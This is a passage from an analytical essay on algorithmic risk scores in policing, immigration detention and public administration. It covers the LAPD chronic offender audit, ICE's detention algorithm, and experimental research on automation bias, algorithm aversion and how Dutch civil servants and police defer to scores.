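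There is good evidence that this feedback loop was weaker than Brayne's account suggests, at least for most people. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) examined a database of 637 people whom the department had labelled chronic offenders. Most had fewer than five police contacts that counted towards their points, though several had between 20 and 45. When officers tried to check on someone's parole conditions or otherwise make contact, they failed to find the person about 70 per cent of the time. The loop may have been strong for a few people and barely present for the rest, but the records were too poor to confirm this because the auditors often couldn't tell whether the programme had prompted a particular stop.

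The score also depends on what counts as a contact. The official criteria referred to a "quality police contact", but no document defined the term. Staff told the auditors that it meant a contact connected with a gun. Under that definition a stop for jaywalking would add no points, but the officer who described such a stop to Brayne counted it. The documents also did not say which crimes were violent, who belonged to a gang, or whether an arrest counted if prosecutors rejected the case. An analyst had to make these judgements before calculating a score.

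Five of the eight Areas that the auditors visited chose people on informal referrals from officers rather than on their points. Three of those five worked out the points afterwards so that they could enter the names in the database, and the other two did not use the system. The database contained 112 people with zero points. Among the people whose points it broke down, 44 per cent had at most one arrest for a violent crime. Anyone who saw a person's total in the database might have assumed that the person had been chosen because of it, but some people were chosen on an officer's opinion.

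One police captain told Brayne that the approach was "just math". Officers also told her that the department adopted the points partly to comply with the law, because it did not want to appear to be targeting people by race or compiling a list of gang associates. Porter described a similar use of numbers as protection.

### Thresholds and bands

The Los Angeles list had room for twelve names whatever their totals. Other systems flag everyone above a certain score, and someone has to choose that score. Suppose that 1,000,000 travellers cross a border and 100 of them are real targets, the people whom the agency is trying to find. The system catches 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

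*targets flagged = 90% × 100 = 90*

*others flagged = 1% × 999,900 = 9,999*

*share of flagged people who are targets = 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%*

More than 99 of every 100 people flagged are harmless, even though the system classifies 99 per cent of all travellers correctly. A system that flagged nobody would classify 99.99 per cent of them correctly. Still, a flag raises the chance that someone is a target from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112, which could easily justify a second look at a passport but not an arrest.

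If the agency set a stricter threshold, the system might catch only 60 targets but flag only 0.1 per cent of the others, or about 1,000 people. Then 5.7 per cent of those flagged would be targets. The change would spare roughly 9,000 innocent people and let 30 more targets through. A data analyst can calculate these numbers but not whether the trade-off is a good one, which depends on what the targets might do, what officers do to the people they stop, and how much each matters. If the analyst sets the threshold anyway, perhaps by keeping the software's default, she makes that decision in place of whoever should have made it.

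Labels can hide how low a risk is. Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 released prisoners will commit a serious violent offence within a year, and that a score puts 1,000 of them in a top band with three times the average risk, or 3 per cent. Then 30 people in the band will commit such an offence and 970 will not. The other 70 offenders are outside the band. "High risk" is accurate if it means high compared with other prisoners, but a parole officer who reads the label on one man's file is likely to wonder whether he will hurt someone, and he very probably won't.

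The band can still be useful. If the prison service had enough staff to support only 1,000 people, it would reach about 30 future offenders by choosing the people in this band and about 10 by choosing at random. But the band would be a poor reason to keep all 1,000 in prison for another year. Each action based on a band therefore needs its own justification, and evidence that the score ranks people well is only part of it.

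### Detention by formula

The Risk Classification Assessment is software that ICE has used nationwide since early 2013 to recommend whether to detain people while their immigration cases proceed. It is separate from the Hurricane Score. An ICE officer answers questions about the person, and the software combines the answers with database records to produce one risk level for public safety and another for flight, or absconding. In its original form, it then recommended release, detention with the possibility of bond, detention without bond, or leaving the decision to a supervisor.

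Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained the scoring rules through litigation and published them in *Manipulating Risk*. They are strong critics of the system, but the rules come from the government's own documents. In the first version, a total of 0 to 4 points meant a low risk to public safety, 5 to 11 medium and 12 to 53 high. The charge that brought someone to ICE's attention added 4 points if it was assault, 6 if it was robbery and 7 if it was intentional homicide. Drink-driving had a low severity rating, but a special rule raised it to 7 points as well, so a single arrest made someone a medium risk even without a conviction. Training materials also told officers to consider such charges when judging substance abuse, which added to the flight score, so the same arrest could raise both scores.

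Family ties lowered a person's flight score, by 1 point for living with immediate relatives and by 2 for having a spouse or child who was a US citizen. These seem like sensible guesses, and there may be a case for treating drink-driving severely, since it kills people. Evans and Koulish asked for the data that supported the choice of factors and their weights, but received no document that showed where any of them came from.

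Officials kept adjusting the system. At first, someone with a medium risk on both scales got no firm recommendation, and a supervisor decided. Later, the same combination produced a recommendation to detain without bond. In February 2015, ICE replaced nearly all the flight-risk factors with the person's date of entry, in line with the Obama administration's policy of prioritizing recent arrivals. *The Human Factor*, a study of 1.4 million of these cases, counts 19 versions between 2012 and 2016 and argues that the edits reflected a back-and-forth between the algorithm and its users' preferences. Officers might therefore agree with the software more often simply because someone had changed it to match their preferences.

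The best-known change came on 5 June 2017, under the first Trump administration, when ICE removed release from the possible recommendations, leaving detention or referral to a supervisor, according to *Risk Assessment as Policy*. The Department of Homeland Security confirmed the removal in a statement published by Defense One (2018), saying it was meant to "better align" ICE's processes with the president's executive order on border security. The department did not claim to have found that migrants were more likely to abscond than it had thought.

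Accounts agree that the system could no longer recommend release, but differ on which recommendations remained. Defense One wrote that it now always recommended "detain", which leaves out the referrals. An ICE spokesperson told The Daily Dot that it could still make recommendations about bond, whereas The Intercept (2020) reported that records obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union showed the bond option disappearing in 2015. ICE staff could still override the recommendation.

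A government may decide to detain more people, subject to the courts. Evans and Koulish argue that this use of the system was unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court has accepted immigration detention only as a response to flight risk or danger. Even if it was constitutional, the system obscured the policy from the officers applying it. An officer who read "detain" at the end of a long risk assessment had good reason to think that the result came from the answers about that particular migrant. If the earlier version would have released the migrant, the result came from the executive order instead. Had ICE sent its staff a memo telling them to stop releasing people, they would at least have known that it was a policy.

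### Can outsiders check the rules?

Defenders of scoring can fairly reply that people can inspect a written rule. An officer who stops men on a hunch also chooses what to look for and how much it matters, but she may not be able to describe those choices, and they may change within a day. The Los Angeles auditors could count the people with zero points because those people were listed in a database. The police chief cancelled the chronic offender programme after their report, and MyNewsLA quotes him citing the programme's poor results and concerns about whether the algorithm was fair.

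Evans and Koulish found that the ICE software classified people with certain removal charges related to domestic violence as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had excluded those charges. Because the mistake was in the software, someone could find it by reading a document and fix it everywhere with one edit, which would have been impossible if thousands of officers had each misremembered the statute. But a single edit can also do harm everywhere, as the removal of the release option did.

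The reply depends on access, which can be hard to get. Koulish and a colleague first requested records about the ICE system in 2011. When he, Evans and others asked for the scoring rules in 2014, the department said it had no such records. A federal lawsuit led to a settlement in January 2017, but the lawyers then had to dispute whether the department was complying with it. Access can be just as hard to get from private suppliers. Winters notes that the maker of COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, treats the weights as a trade secret, and that agencies often don't know how the products they buy work.

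Besides the formula, an auditor needs the definition of each item, since "police contact" could mean a jaywalking stop or a gun incident. She also needs every version with its dates, because a test of one version is weak evidence about the next. Chicago's police used several versions of their model, and according to the city's inspector general, nobody evaluated versions two through five. The auditor also needs individual records showing the inputs, the recommendation and the official's final decision, so that she can find out how the rules affect people. The people scored need to see their own entries too, because they are the most likely to notice a conviction that belongs to somebody else. ICE did not show the results of its assessment to migrants, their lawyers or the immigration judges who reviewed detention.

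Finally, she needs to know what happened afterwards, including to people the system rated low risk. For detention, this may be impossible even with full access. A detained person cannot miss a hearing, so nobody can check whether the software rated him a flight risk correctly. The fewer people ICE releases, the fewer cases she can learn from. She might have to use cases from before 2017 and assume that people ICE has arrested since then would have behaved the same way.

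## Why do people follow a machine that is wrong?

A sensible officer will usually follow an aid that is usually right, so she will follow some of its errors. It helps to work out how much weight a machine's output deserves before asking why people follow it too often.

### How much weight a flag deserves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 3 mean one chance for and three against, or 25 per cent. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the traveller is carrying undeclared goods than if she isn't. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the ratios multiply:

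*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the flag × likelihood ratio of the officer's own evidence*

Suppose an aid flags 90 per cent of the travellers who carry goods (its sensitivity) and passes 90 per cent of those who don't (its specificity). Carriers are then nine times as likely as other travellers to be flagged, so the flag's likelihood ratio is 9. The officer has also questioned a flagged traveller, who gave calm and consistent answers. Such answers are four times as common among harmless people as among carriers, so their likelihood ratio is 1/4. Multiplying the two ratios gives a combined ratio of 9 × 1/4 = 2.25.

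If the prior odds were even, perhaps because investigators chose this flight after a tip-off, the posterior odds are 2.25 to 1, a 69 per cent chance that the traveller is carrying goods. The flag is probably right, despite the reassuring conversation. In an ordinary queue where 1 traveller in 100 carries goods, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the posterior odds are 2.25 to 99, a chance of 2.2 per cent. The flag is almost certainly wrong, although the aid, the traveller's answers and the officer's reasoning about them are the same as before. An officer who moved from the targeted flight to the ordinary queue and kept her old habits would start to over-rely on the aid, even though she trusted it no more than before.

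Only 10 per cent of carriers get no flag, compared with 90 per cent of other travellers, so a missing flag is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1/9. It is therefore reasonable to look less closely at people the aid has not flagged, although anyone who does so will sometimes miss a carrier.

The multiplication fails if the evidence is not independent. An officer may notice a one-way ticket, see a high score and feel doubly sure, even though the ticket is one of the reasons for the score. She can avoid counting the ticket twice only if she knows what went into the score, and her screen rarely shows that.

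### Students and pilots in simulators

The best-known attempt to measure the harm from an imperfect aid is an experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka's report to NASA describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving circle while watching a map and four gauges. All of them had accurate instruments, and half also had the imperfect aid.

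| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The unaided figure for wrong instructions comes from subtracting the other rows from the total.)

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

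In the 1999 experiment, students with the aid did better over all 100 events than students without it. They handled about eleven more events correctly where the aid was right and about six fewer where it failed. If their behaviour had stayed the same, the aid would have remained useful overall until it was wrong about one time in five. The paper's abstract reports that the unaided students outperformed the others, and Aviation Today (2000) wrote that the difference should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. Both are right, but only about the events on which the aid failed. The experiment is equally good evidence that aids create errors people would not otherwise make and that an aid can be worth having despite them.

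Professional pilots made the same kinds of error. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed without warning, for instance by not making an altitude change the crew had entered. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of these failures. They also received a false message that an engine was on fire, and all of them shut the engine down, although no other instrument supported the message.

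The study had no group flying without automation, so it cannot show how many of the failures the pilots would have missed anyway. Shutting down the engine is also easier to defend than obeying a wrong instruction about a gauge, because an aircraft can usually fly on its remaining engine, while ignoring a real fire could kill everyone aboard. But when the pilots explained their decisions, many recalled other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown them. Those accounts are harder to defend, because they would have led an investigator to conclude that the pilots had checked for other evidence of a fire.

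### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

An officer who follows a wrong score may never have looked at the evidence against it, or she may have seen that evidence and given it too little weight. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) calls the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. The article treats the weak kind as a form of negligence and the strong kind as more troubling, because the officer has handed her judgement to the machine. The simulator experiments cannot easily distinguish the two, since a student who pressed the wrong button might have done either.

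Skitka tested whether people overlook evidence that contradicts the computer or see it and discount it, using written scenarios that put all the evidence in front of the participants. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine plane. After a loud bang, the computer recommended shutting down engine 1, but the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down 18 times, each time with a stated reliability for the computer and for the gauges, from 50 to 90 per cent. On average they favoured neither source and followed whichever was more reliable. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear power station gave the same result. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to look at the other instruments.

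This is reasonable evidence for her conclusion, but the average combines two clusters of students. In the aircraft scenario, one cluster chose the computer about two-thirds of the time, and the other chose the gauges about as often. Many people can therefore have a preference even when the average is balanced, because opposite preferences cancel out. The students also had no other task to distract them, and they knew the exact reliability of each source, which an official almost never does.

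In the car and nuclear scenarios, participants also tended to side with whichever source recommended action. In half of the scenarios, the computer recommended stopping the engine or shutting down the reactor while the gauges showed nothing wrong, and in the other half the roles were reversed. Drivers lost the preference for action when stopping meant pulling over in a dangerous part of town. In the earlier simulator experiments, the aid's wrong instructions were generally to press a button when the instruments called for no action or a different one. Some of those commission errors may therefore reflect a bias towards acting, which would also affect someone following a human colleague.

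The pilots' false memories suggest that looking and not looking are not entirely distinct. A person can look at a gauge, expecting it to confirm the warning, and fail to take in what it shows. Dietrich Manzey, a German engineering psychologist, and his colleagues (2012) found signs of this in people who followed a wrong diagnosis of a simulated technical fault even though they had called up the readings that contradicted it. Records of which screens an official opened would not reveal this error.

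### Workload, authority and responsibility

People have limited attention and tend to spend it where it seems most needed. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a simulated cockpit while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. The volunteers were supposed to step in whenever the system missed one. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. Volunteers who only had to watch the engines caught nearly all of the failures. This suggests that people could detect the failures but lacked the attention to do so under the heavier load.

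People can also run short of attention when they have only one task. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, summarise an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that automation bias depends more on mental load than on doing several tasks at once. People were more likely to trust an output unduly when it was harder to verify. An officer who has to read a long file to check a one-line score may be overloaded even with nothing else to do.

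Another common explanation is that people wrongly treat machines as authorities, crediting them with better judgement than their own. This may well apply when an officer has no means of checking a score. But it poorly explains why Skitka's students followed the aid. They knew that the instruments were perfect and the aid was not, and they even underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94 per cent.

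Some students did feel that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map, and they tended to make more errors of both kinds. The correlations were moderate to strong, between 0.44 and 0.66. But the students answered after the flights, so the feeling might have been a result of relying on the aid rather than the reason for it.

People behave similarly with human colleagues. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes as people working alone. Psychologists call this social loafing. It would explain why, in another of Skitka's simulator studies, 48 pairs made no fewer omission or commission errors than 48 students flying alone. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so the study does not rule out that a second person with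 no other task would help, though many second reviewers in real agencies do have other work.

In Mosier and colleagues' study, telling airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and made fewer errors, but this result came from an analysis run after the main one. Conscientiousness may explain it, since conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

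### How success breeds inattention

Researchers long studied automation bias separately from complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less than one should. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, combined the two in one model centred on attention.

The model starts with complacency potential, a person's readiness to leave things to the machine. This depends on the person's character and attitudes, and on how reliable and consistent the machine has been. When busy, a person with this readiness checks other sources less often or less carefully. This does no harm as long as the machine is right. But if the machine fails to flag a problem, the inattention leads to an omission error, and if it gives a wrong instruction, to a commission error. Both complacency and automation bias have been reported in experts as well as novices.

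When someone skips a check and nothing bad happens, skipping the next one feels safer, and a long run of successes can produce what psychologists call learned carelessness. If she notices an error by the machine, she trusts it less and checks more carefully for a while. But she can easily miss the error. In Skitka's simulator, a gauge that went into the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds even if nobody responded, so a student who missed it saw nothing wrong when she next looked.

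A border officer who waves through a man with a low score is in much the same position. If he was carrying undeclared goods, he leaves the airport with them. The officer will see hundreds of low scores that seem to have been right, and has no way of telling which were wrong.

The model connects findings that otherwise seem unrelated, but it is hard to refute. A person's character, their workload and the machine's record can all raise or lower attention, so almost any pattern of errors will fit some combination of them. The model's most useful prediction is that people will grow careless even with a seriously flawed machine if its faults stay hidden.

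### When a check is worth making

It also matters whether more checking would have been worth the trouble. Suppose for simplicity that a check always reveals an error. Then it pays to check when:

*probability of error × loss from an undetected error > cost of the check*

Suppose an uncaught error causes a loss of 100 and a check takes time and effort worth 2 in the same units. If the aid is wrong 5 per cent of the time, skipping a check carries an expected loss of 5, so the officer should check. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 1, so she should not. The break-even error rate is 2 per cent.

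Over 1,000 cases, the less reliable aid makes 50 errors. The officer checks every case and finds them all, at a cost of 2,000. The more reliable aid makes 10 errors, and she finds none of them because she has rightly stopped checking, which results in a loss of 1,000. With the better aid, undetected errors rise from 0 to 10, and from zero to 100 per cent of the aid's errors, but the total cost halves. An inspector who looked only at the failures would blame the officer, although she had followed the best policy available to her.

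A missed failure does not prove bias. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray argued around 2000 that even someone who looks at every instrument exactly as often as she should will sometimes be looking at the wrong one when a fault appears. To show that she was complacent, a researcher has to work out how often she should have looked and then show that she looked less often. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) likewise argue that researchers are too quick to blame complacency when people miss something an alerting tool failed to mark. The operator may instead have been deciding under uncertainty and counted the lack of an alert as evidence that nothing was wrong. If a missing alert is nine times as likely when there is no problem as when there is one, it can reasonably decide an ambiguous case.

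Skitka's students do not seem to have gained anything from the attention they saved on the gauges, which makes it more likely that their reliance on the aid was a true bias rather than a sensible way to save effort. They did have reasons to skip the gauges, since looking at one took their eyes off the joystick task for a moment and they had little to lose from a mistake. But if they had been trading one task for the other, those with the aid should have steered better than those without it, and there was no significant difference. Those with the aid also did not find the work easier or report making less effort.

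For officials, the economic defence of not checking depends on conditions that often fail. Suppose the aid is wrong for 10 in 1,000 travellers, and 5 of those errors fall among 50 people with common surnames, whose records the system tends to mix up. The error rate for those 50 is 10 per cent. If each check costs 2 and each undetected error costs 100, checking only those 50 people costs 100 and leaves 5 errors undetected elsewhere, for a total of 600. Checking no one costs 1,000. An officer who never checks is therefore making a mistake, even though the average error rate of 1 per cent seems to justify not checking.

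The person who does the check may also not be the person harmed by an error. Suppose an error burdens a traveller with 100 units of harm, through missed flights and humiliation, and the officer with 10 units of paperwork. If the aid is wrong 5 per cent of the time, skipping the check burdens her with 0.5 units on average, while making it burdens her with 2. Skipping it is therefore sensible for her, even though travellers suffer as a result. Her reasoning is not at fault, so training her to reason better would not change her decision.

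Working out whether a check is worthwhile also requires the aid's error rate, which somebody has to measure by checking. If everyone stops checking because the aid was wrong only 1 per cent of the time last year, nobody will notice when an update raises the figure to 6 per cent. So the agency has reason to check a sample of cases even when no single check is worth the effort.

### Following AI that gives answers

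The aids in the simulator studies announced events or recommended actions. A chatbot can also supply a finished answer with an argument for it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, on how people respond to such answers. The experiments used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

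Shaw and Nave let participants consult an AI assistant and secretly controlled whether it gave the right answer. Compared with people who had no assistant, participants in the first experiment were about 25 percentage points more accurate when the assistant was right and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. A faulty assistant still lowered accuracy in later experiments that added time pressure, or payment and feedback. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

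Many people get such questions wrong without help, but the fall in accuracy compared with unaided people shows that the assistant misled some who would otherwise have answered correctly. Reluctance to do difficult checks cannot easily explain this, because anyone who wonders whether the ball costs 10 cents can add up the prices and see within seconds that the total is $1.20. But people have less reason to check a trick question with little at stake than a decision about detaining someone, and officials usually have knowledge of their own to compare with the answer.

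Shaw and Nave propose that AI now acts as a "System 3" of human thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes it as no less influential in today's decisions than either of the other two. But the older idea that people use a machine's output as a shortcut can explain the experimental results without a third system, because it already predicts that people will do better when the machine is right and worse when it is wrong.

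Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies, published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants. Their review suggests that automation bias varies considerably with the user and the task. Professional experience, knowledge of AI, how trust develops over time and how hard the output is to verify all play a part, and Romeo and Conti argue that neither excessive trust nor inattention is a sufficient explanation. Automation bias also interacts with confirmation bias, which can produce selective adherence, where users follow the system mainly when it supports what they already believe. The review found that explanations from the system often fail to improve decisions, and it sees more promise in getting users to verify the output.

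Romeo and Conti reviewed only work on automation bias or over-reliance, and excluded studies of trust that did not address it. Their review can therefore help explain what makes over-reliance worse, but it cannot show whether people follow bad machine advice more often than they reject good advice. They also excluded conference proceedings, where computer scientists publish much of their research on how people use AI.

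### Why people reject a machine that is right

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean over-reliance on automation and "disuse" to mean neglecting automation that would have helped. In experiments on disuse, researchers have often asked people to choose between a formula and a person.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) ran the most influential of these studies, *Algorithm Aversion*. In several of their experiments, the task was to use information from past business students' applications, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well each student had done. A statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants first saw the model's predictions alongside the true results, some saw a human's or made their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the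 model's next predictions or on a human's.

Human forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's on this task, and about 90 per cent more on a second task, estimating the number of air passengers from each US state. Most participants who had not seen the model at work chose it, but in the first experiment only about a quarter of those who had seen it did. Even people who had watched the model beat the human were less willing to rely on it than people who had seen neither forecast.

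Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in a model faster than in a human who made the same mistakes. Losing some confidence in a model after seeing it make mistakes is rational, but judging it more harshly than the human is not. A formula that is off by 10 points is still the better choice if the person who would replace it is off by 12. Many people seem to expect a machine to be nearly perfect, so they take one visible error as proof of a defect, whereas they expect humans to make mistakes and learn from them.

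People can also favour advice from an algorithm. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, asked people to estimate quantities such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave them advice. Participants moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. They had not seen the algorithm fail, like the participants in Dietvorst's experiments who chose the model before seeing it at work. Together, the two sets of results suggest that many people begin with considerable trust in a formula and withdraw too much of it once they see errors.

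In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a tracking task while a display warned them of nearby aircraft. The more false alerts the display gave, the less the pilots complied with it. Their tracking also improved, so ignoring a poor alarm had a benefit. Whether they ignored it too much depends on how many of the alerts were genuine and how much harm missing one could have done.

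An official may therefore trust a system too much or too little depending on which of its errors she sees. The border system described earlier flags 200 of 10,000 travellers and catches 10 of the 50 who carry undeclared goods. The officer hears about the 190 searches that found nothing and may well conclude that the flags are useless, even though a flagged traveller is ten times as likely to carry undeclared goods as the average traveller (5 per cent against 0.5 per cent). She never hears about the other 40 carriers, who were not flagged and walked out of the airport. She could end up disregarding the flags while still trusting that unflagged travellers carry nothing.

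## Do civil servants and police follow wrong advice in experiments?

Much of the classic evidence on automation bias comes from students and airline pilots, who don't decide whether to detain someone or stop a family's benefits. Researchers have since tested civil servants and police officers, usually by asking them to make decisions about short written cases, called vignettes. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) reports three such experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 people. The experiments showed no sign that people follow a score more readily because an algorithm produced it, but this doesn't rule out that people follow wrong scores whatever their source.

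### Three teachers, two jobs

The scenario was based on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite her good record. Participants imagined sitting on the board of a Dutch secondary school. The school had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two, so participants had to choose which one would leave.

A table gave a short summary of a human resources officer's evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 for how well she was likely to perform in future. The three scores were always 4, 6 and 8. Some participants, chosen at random, read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores had proved 95 per cent accurate.

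The score and the written evaluation always conflicted. The teacher who scored 4 never had the worst evaluation and often had the best, so anyone who dismissed her was following the score despite the other evidence.

| | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) |
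| Study 2, March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) |
| Study 3, February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |

The first two studies tested ordinary citizens, a reasonable choice because parents and other volunteers sit on Dutch school boards. Whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants made no detectable difference. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc pooled these studies, the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.77 to 1.48. This ratio is the odds of following the algorithm divided by the odds of following the consultants, so 1 means no difference. At the upper end of the interval, attributing the score to an algorithm rather than to consultants would raise the share who follow it from 10.5 per cent to about 15. The data therefore rule out a large effect but not a modest one. In the third study, civil servants were clearly less willing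 to follow the algorithm than the consultants.

### Deference to a machine and undue deference

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for automation bias by testing whether people follow an algorithm more than they follow a human expert who gives the same advice. They chose this comparison because earlier experiments on risk scores in criminal justice had compared people who saw a score with people who saw no advice. Those experiments could not show whether people were responding to the algorithm or would have responded to any professional's number.

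Automation bias is undue reliance on automated advice, so people can show it even if they defer to an algorithm no more than to a human expert. Suppose 60 per cent of board members dismissed a good teacher because of a worthless score, whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. Comparing the two groups would show no difference, although most members of both had relied on the score far too much.

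Participants in these experiments showed little deference of any kind. In study 1, 11.5 per cent of those who saw the algorithm's scores dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, and 11.2 per cent dismissed the teacher whom neither source had ranked last, so some of those who appeared to follow the score may have been choosing carelessly.

It is harder to say whether participants trusted the score too little, because the teachers were invented and nobody could check which of them would have done well. Participants who believed the claim of 95 per cent accuracy had a strong reason to follow the score, but hardly anyone followed it. They may reasonably have doubted the claim, or thought that a personnel officer would know more about the teacher than a score could show. The experiment shows how people treat advice that other evidence contradicts, which may or may not be wrong.

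The table also showed participants the contradiction. Like Skitka's written scenarios, the Dutch experiments can therefore test whether people discount evidence they have already seen, but not whether a busy board member who sees a 4 would open the personnel file.

### A Moroccan surname

Study 2 also tested selective adherence. The teacher with the 4 had a typical Dutch surname for about half the participants and the surname El Amrani for the others. El Amrani is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, whom many in the Netherlands stereotype negatively. This part of the analysis covered the 792 participants of Dutch descent.

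They dismissed her in 12.3 per cent of cases (47 of 383) when her surname was El Amrani and 8.6 per cent (35 of 409) when it was Dutch, an odds ratio of 1.50 with an interval from 0.95 to 2.40. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had registered their prediction in advance and used a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction. The p-value was 0.042, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The ordinary two-sided test gave 0.083.

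The evidence that people follow algorithms selectively is even weaker when the participants are divided by the source of the advice. Among those who saw the algorithm's scores, the dismissal rate was 11.6 per cent for El Amrani and 10.6 per cent for the teacher with the Dutch surname, a gap of one percentage point. Among those who saw the consultants' scores, the rates were 12.9 and 6.2 per cent. The difference between these two gaps could be chance, so it doesn't show that algorithms protect minorities from prejudice.

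Another weakness of the design is that El Amrani always had the lowest score, so dismissing her and following the score were the same choice. A participant who ignored the scores and wanted to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher would make the same choice as one who trusted a low score more because it fitted a stereotype. To separate the two, the experiment would have had to show some participants El Amrani with a score of 8. It therefore provides some evidence of discrimination and weaker evidence of selective adherence.

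The pattern was reversed among the civil servants in study 3. They dismissed the teacher with the lowest score in 5.0 per cent of cases when her surname was El Amrani and in 8.3 per cent when it was Dutch (odds ratio 0.57, significant in a two-sided test).

### Did the childcare benefits scandal change the result?

Between the second and third studies, the Dutch government resigned over a scandal about childcare benefits. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, the tax authority used a learning algorithm to pick out high-risk applicants, and nationality was one of its criteria. Officials checked the flagged applications by hand and could ask families for more information. They still wrongly accused families, most of them with dual nationality, of fraud and demanded repayments that reached tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt or broke up.

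The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. The parliamentary report *Unprecedented Injustice* came out in December 2020, the government resigned in mid-January 2021, and the survey for study 3 began on 2 February.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call the scandal a textbook example of an algorithm's bias combining with the biases of officials. It shows that a manual check can fail. But they do not report how often officials rejected a flag, so it is unclear how much the officials deferred to the algorithm and how much they would have suspected the same families anyway.

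They also think that the scandal explains why study 3 came out differently, and some evidence supports this. A third of the civil servants named the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. If the scandal made people distrust algorithms, those who had not known that public bodies used them should have been less affected. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the consultants, and the difference was not significant.

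This test is weak, however. The gap is in the same direction as in the full sample, and 498 people are too few to distinguish a gap of 1.9 points from one of 3.8. The published figures imply that, among civil servants who knew about such algorithms, about 4 per cent followed the algorithm and 8 to 9 per cent followed the consultants. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Knowledge of government algorithms was also not randomly assigned, so the people who had it may already have been sceptics.

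The reversal over the teacher's surname is even harder to explain. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt that civil servants are simply less prejudiced than other people, since other research finds discrimination among trained professionals too. They give more weight to the possibility that participants wanted to look unprejudiced, particularly on a survey panel linked to the government. But the scandal would have strengthened that wish too, and officials who had become more careful would give the same answers as those who had only become more concerned about appearances. A survey of civil servants from before the scandal would help settle this, but only study 3 of the three included them as a group.

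The scandal remains a plausible explanation, especially for the distrust of algorithms, because the gap between citizens and civil servants was much larger in the share who followed the algorithm than in the share who followed the consultants. If this explanation is right, an official's deference depends partly on what is in the news at the time, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

### Police officers and escape routes

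Few of the civil servants selected teachers as part of their jobs. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, gave 124 Dutch police officers a task closer to their own work. In each vignette, a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing had just taken place, and the officer had to help close off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two locations. The officers completed 294 vignettes in total.

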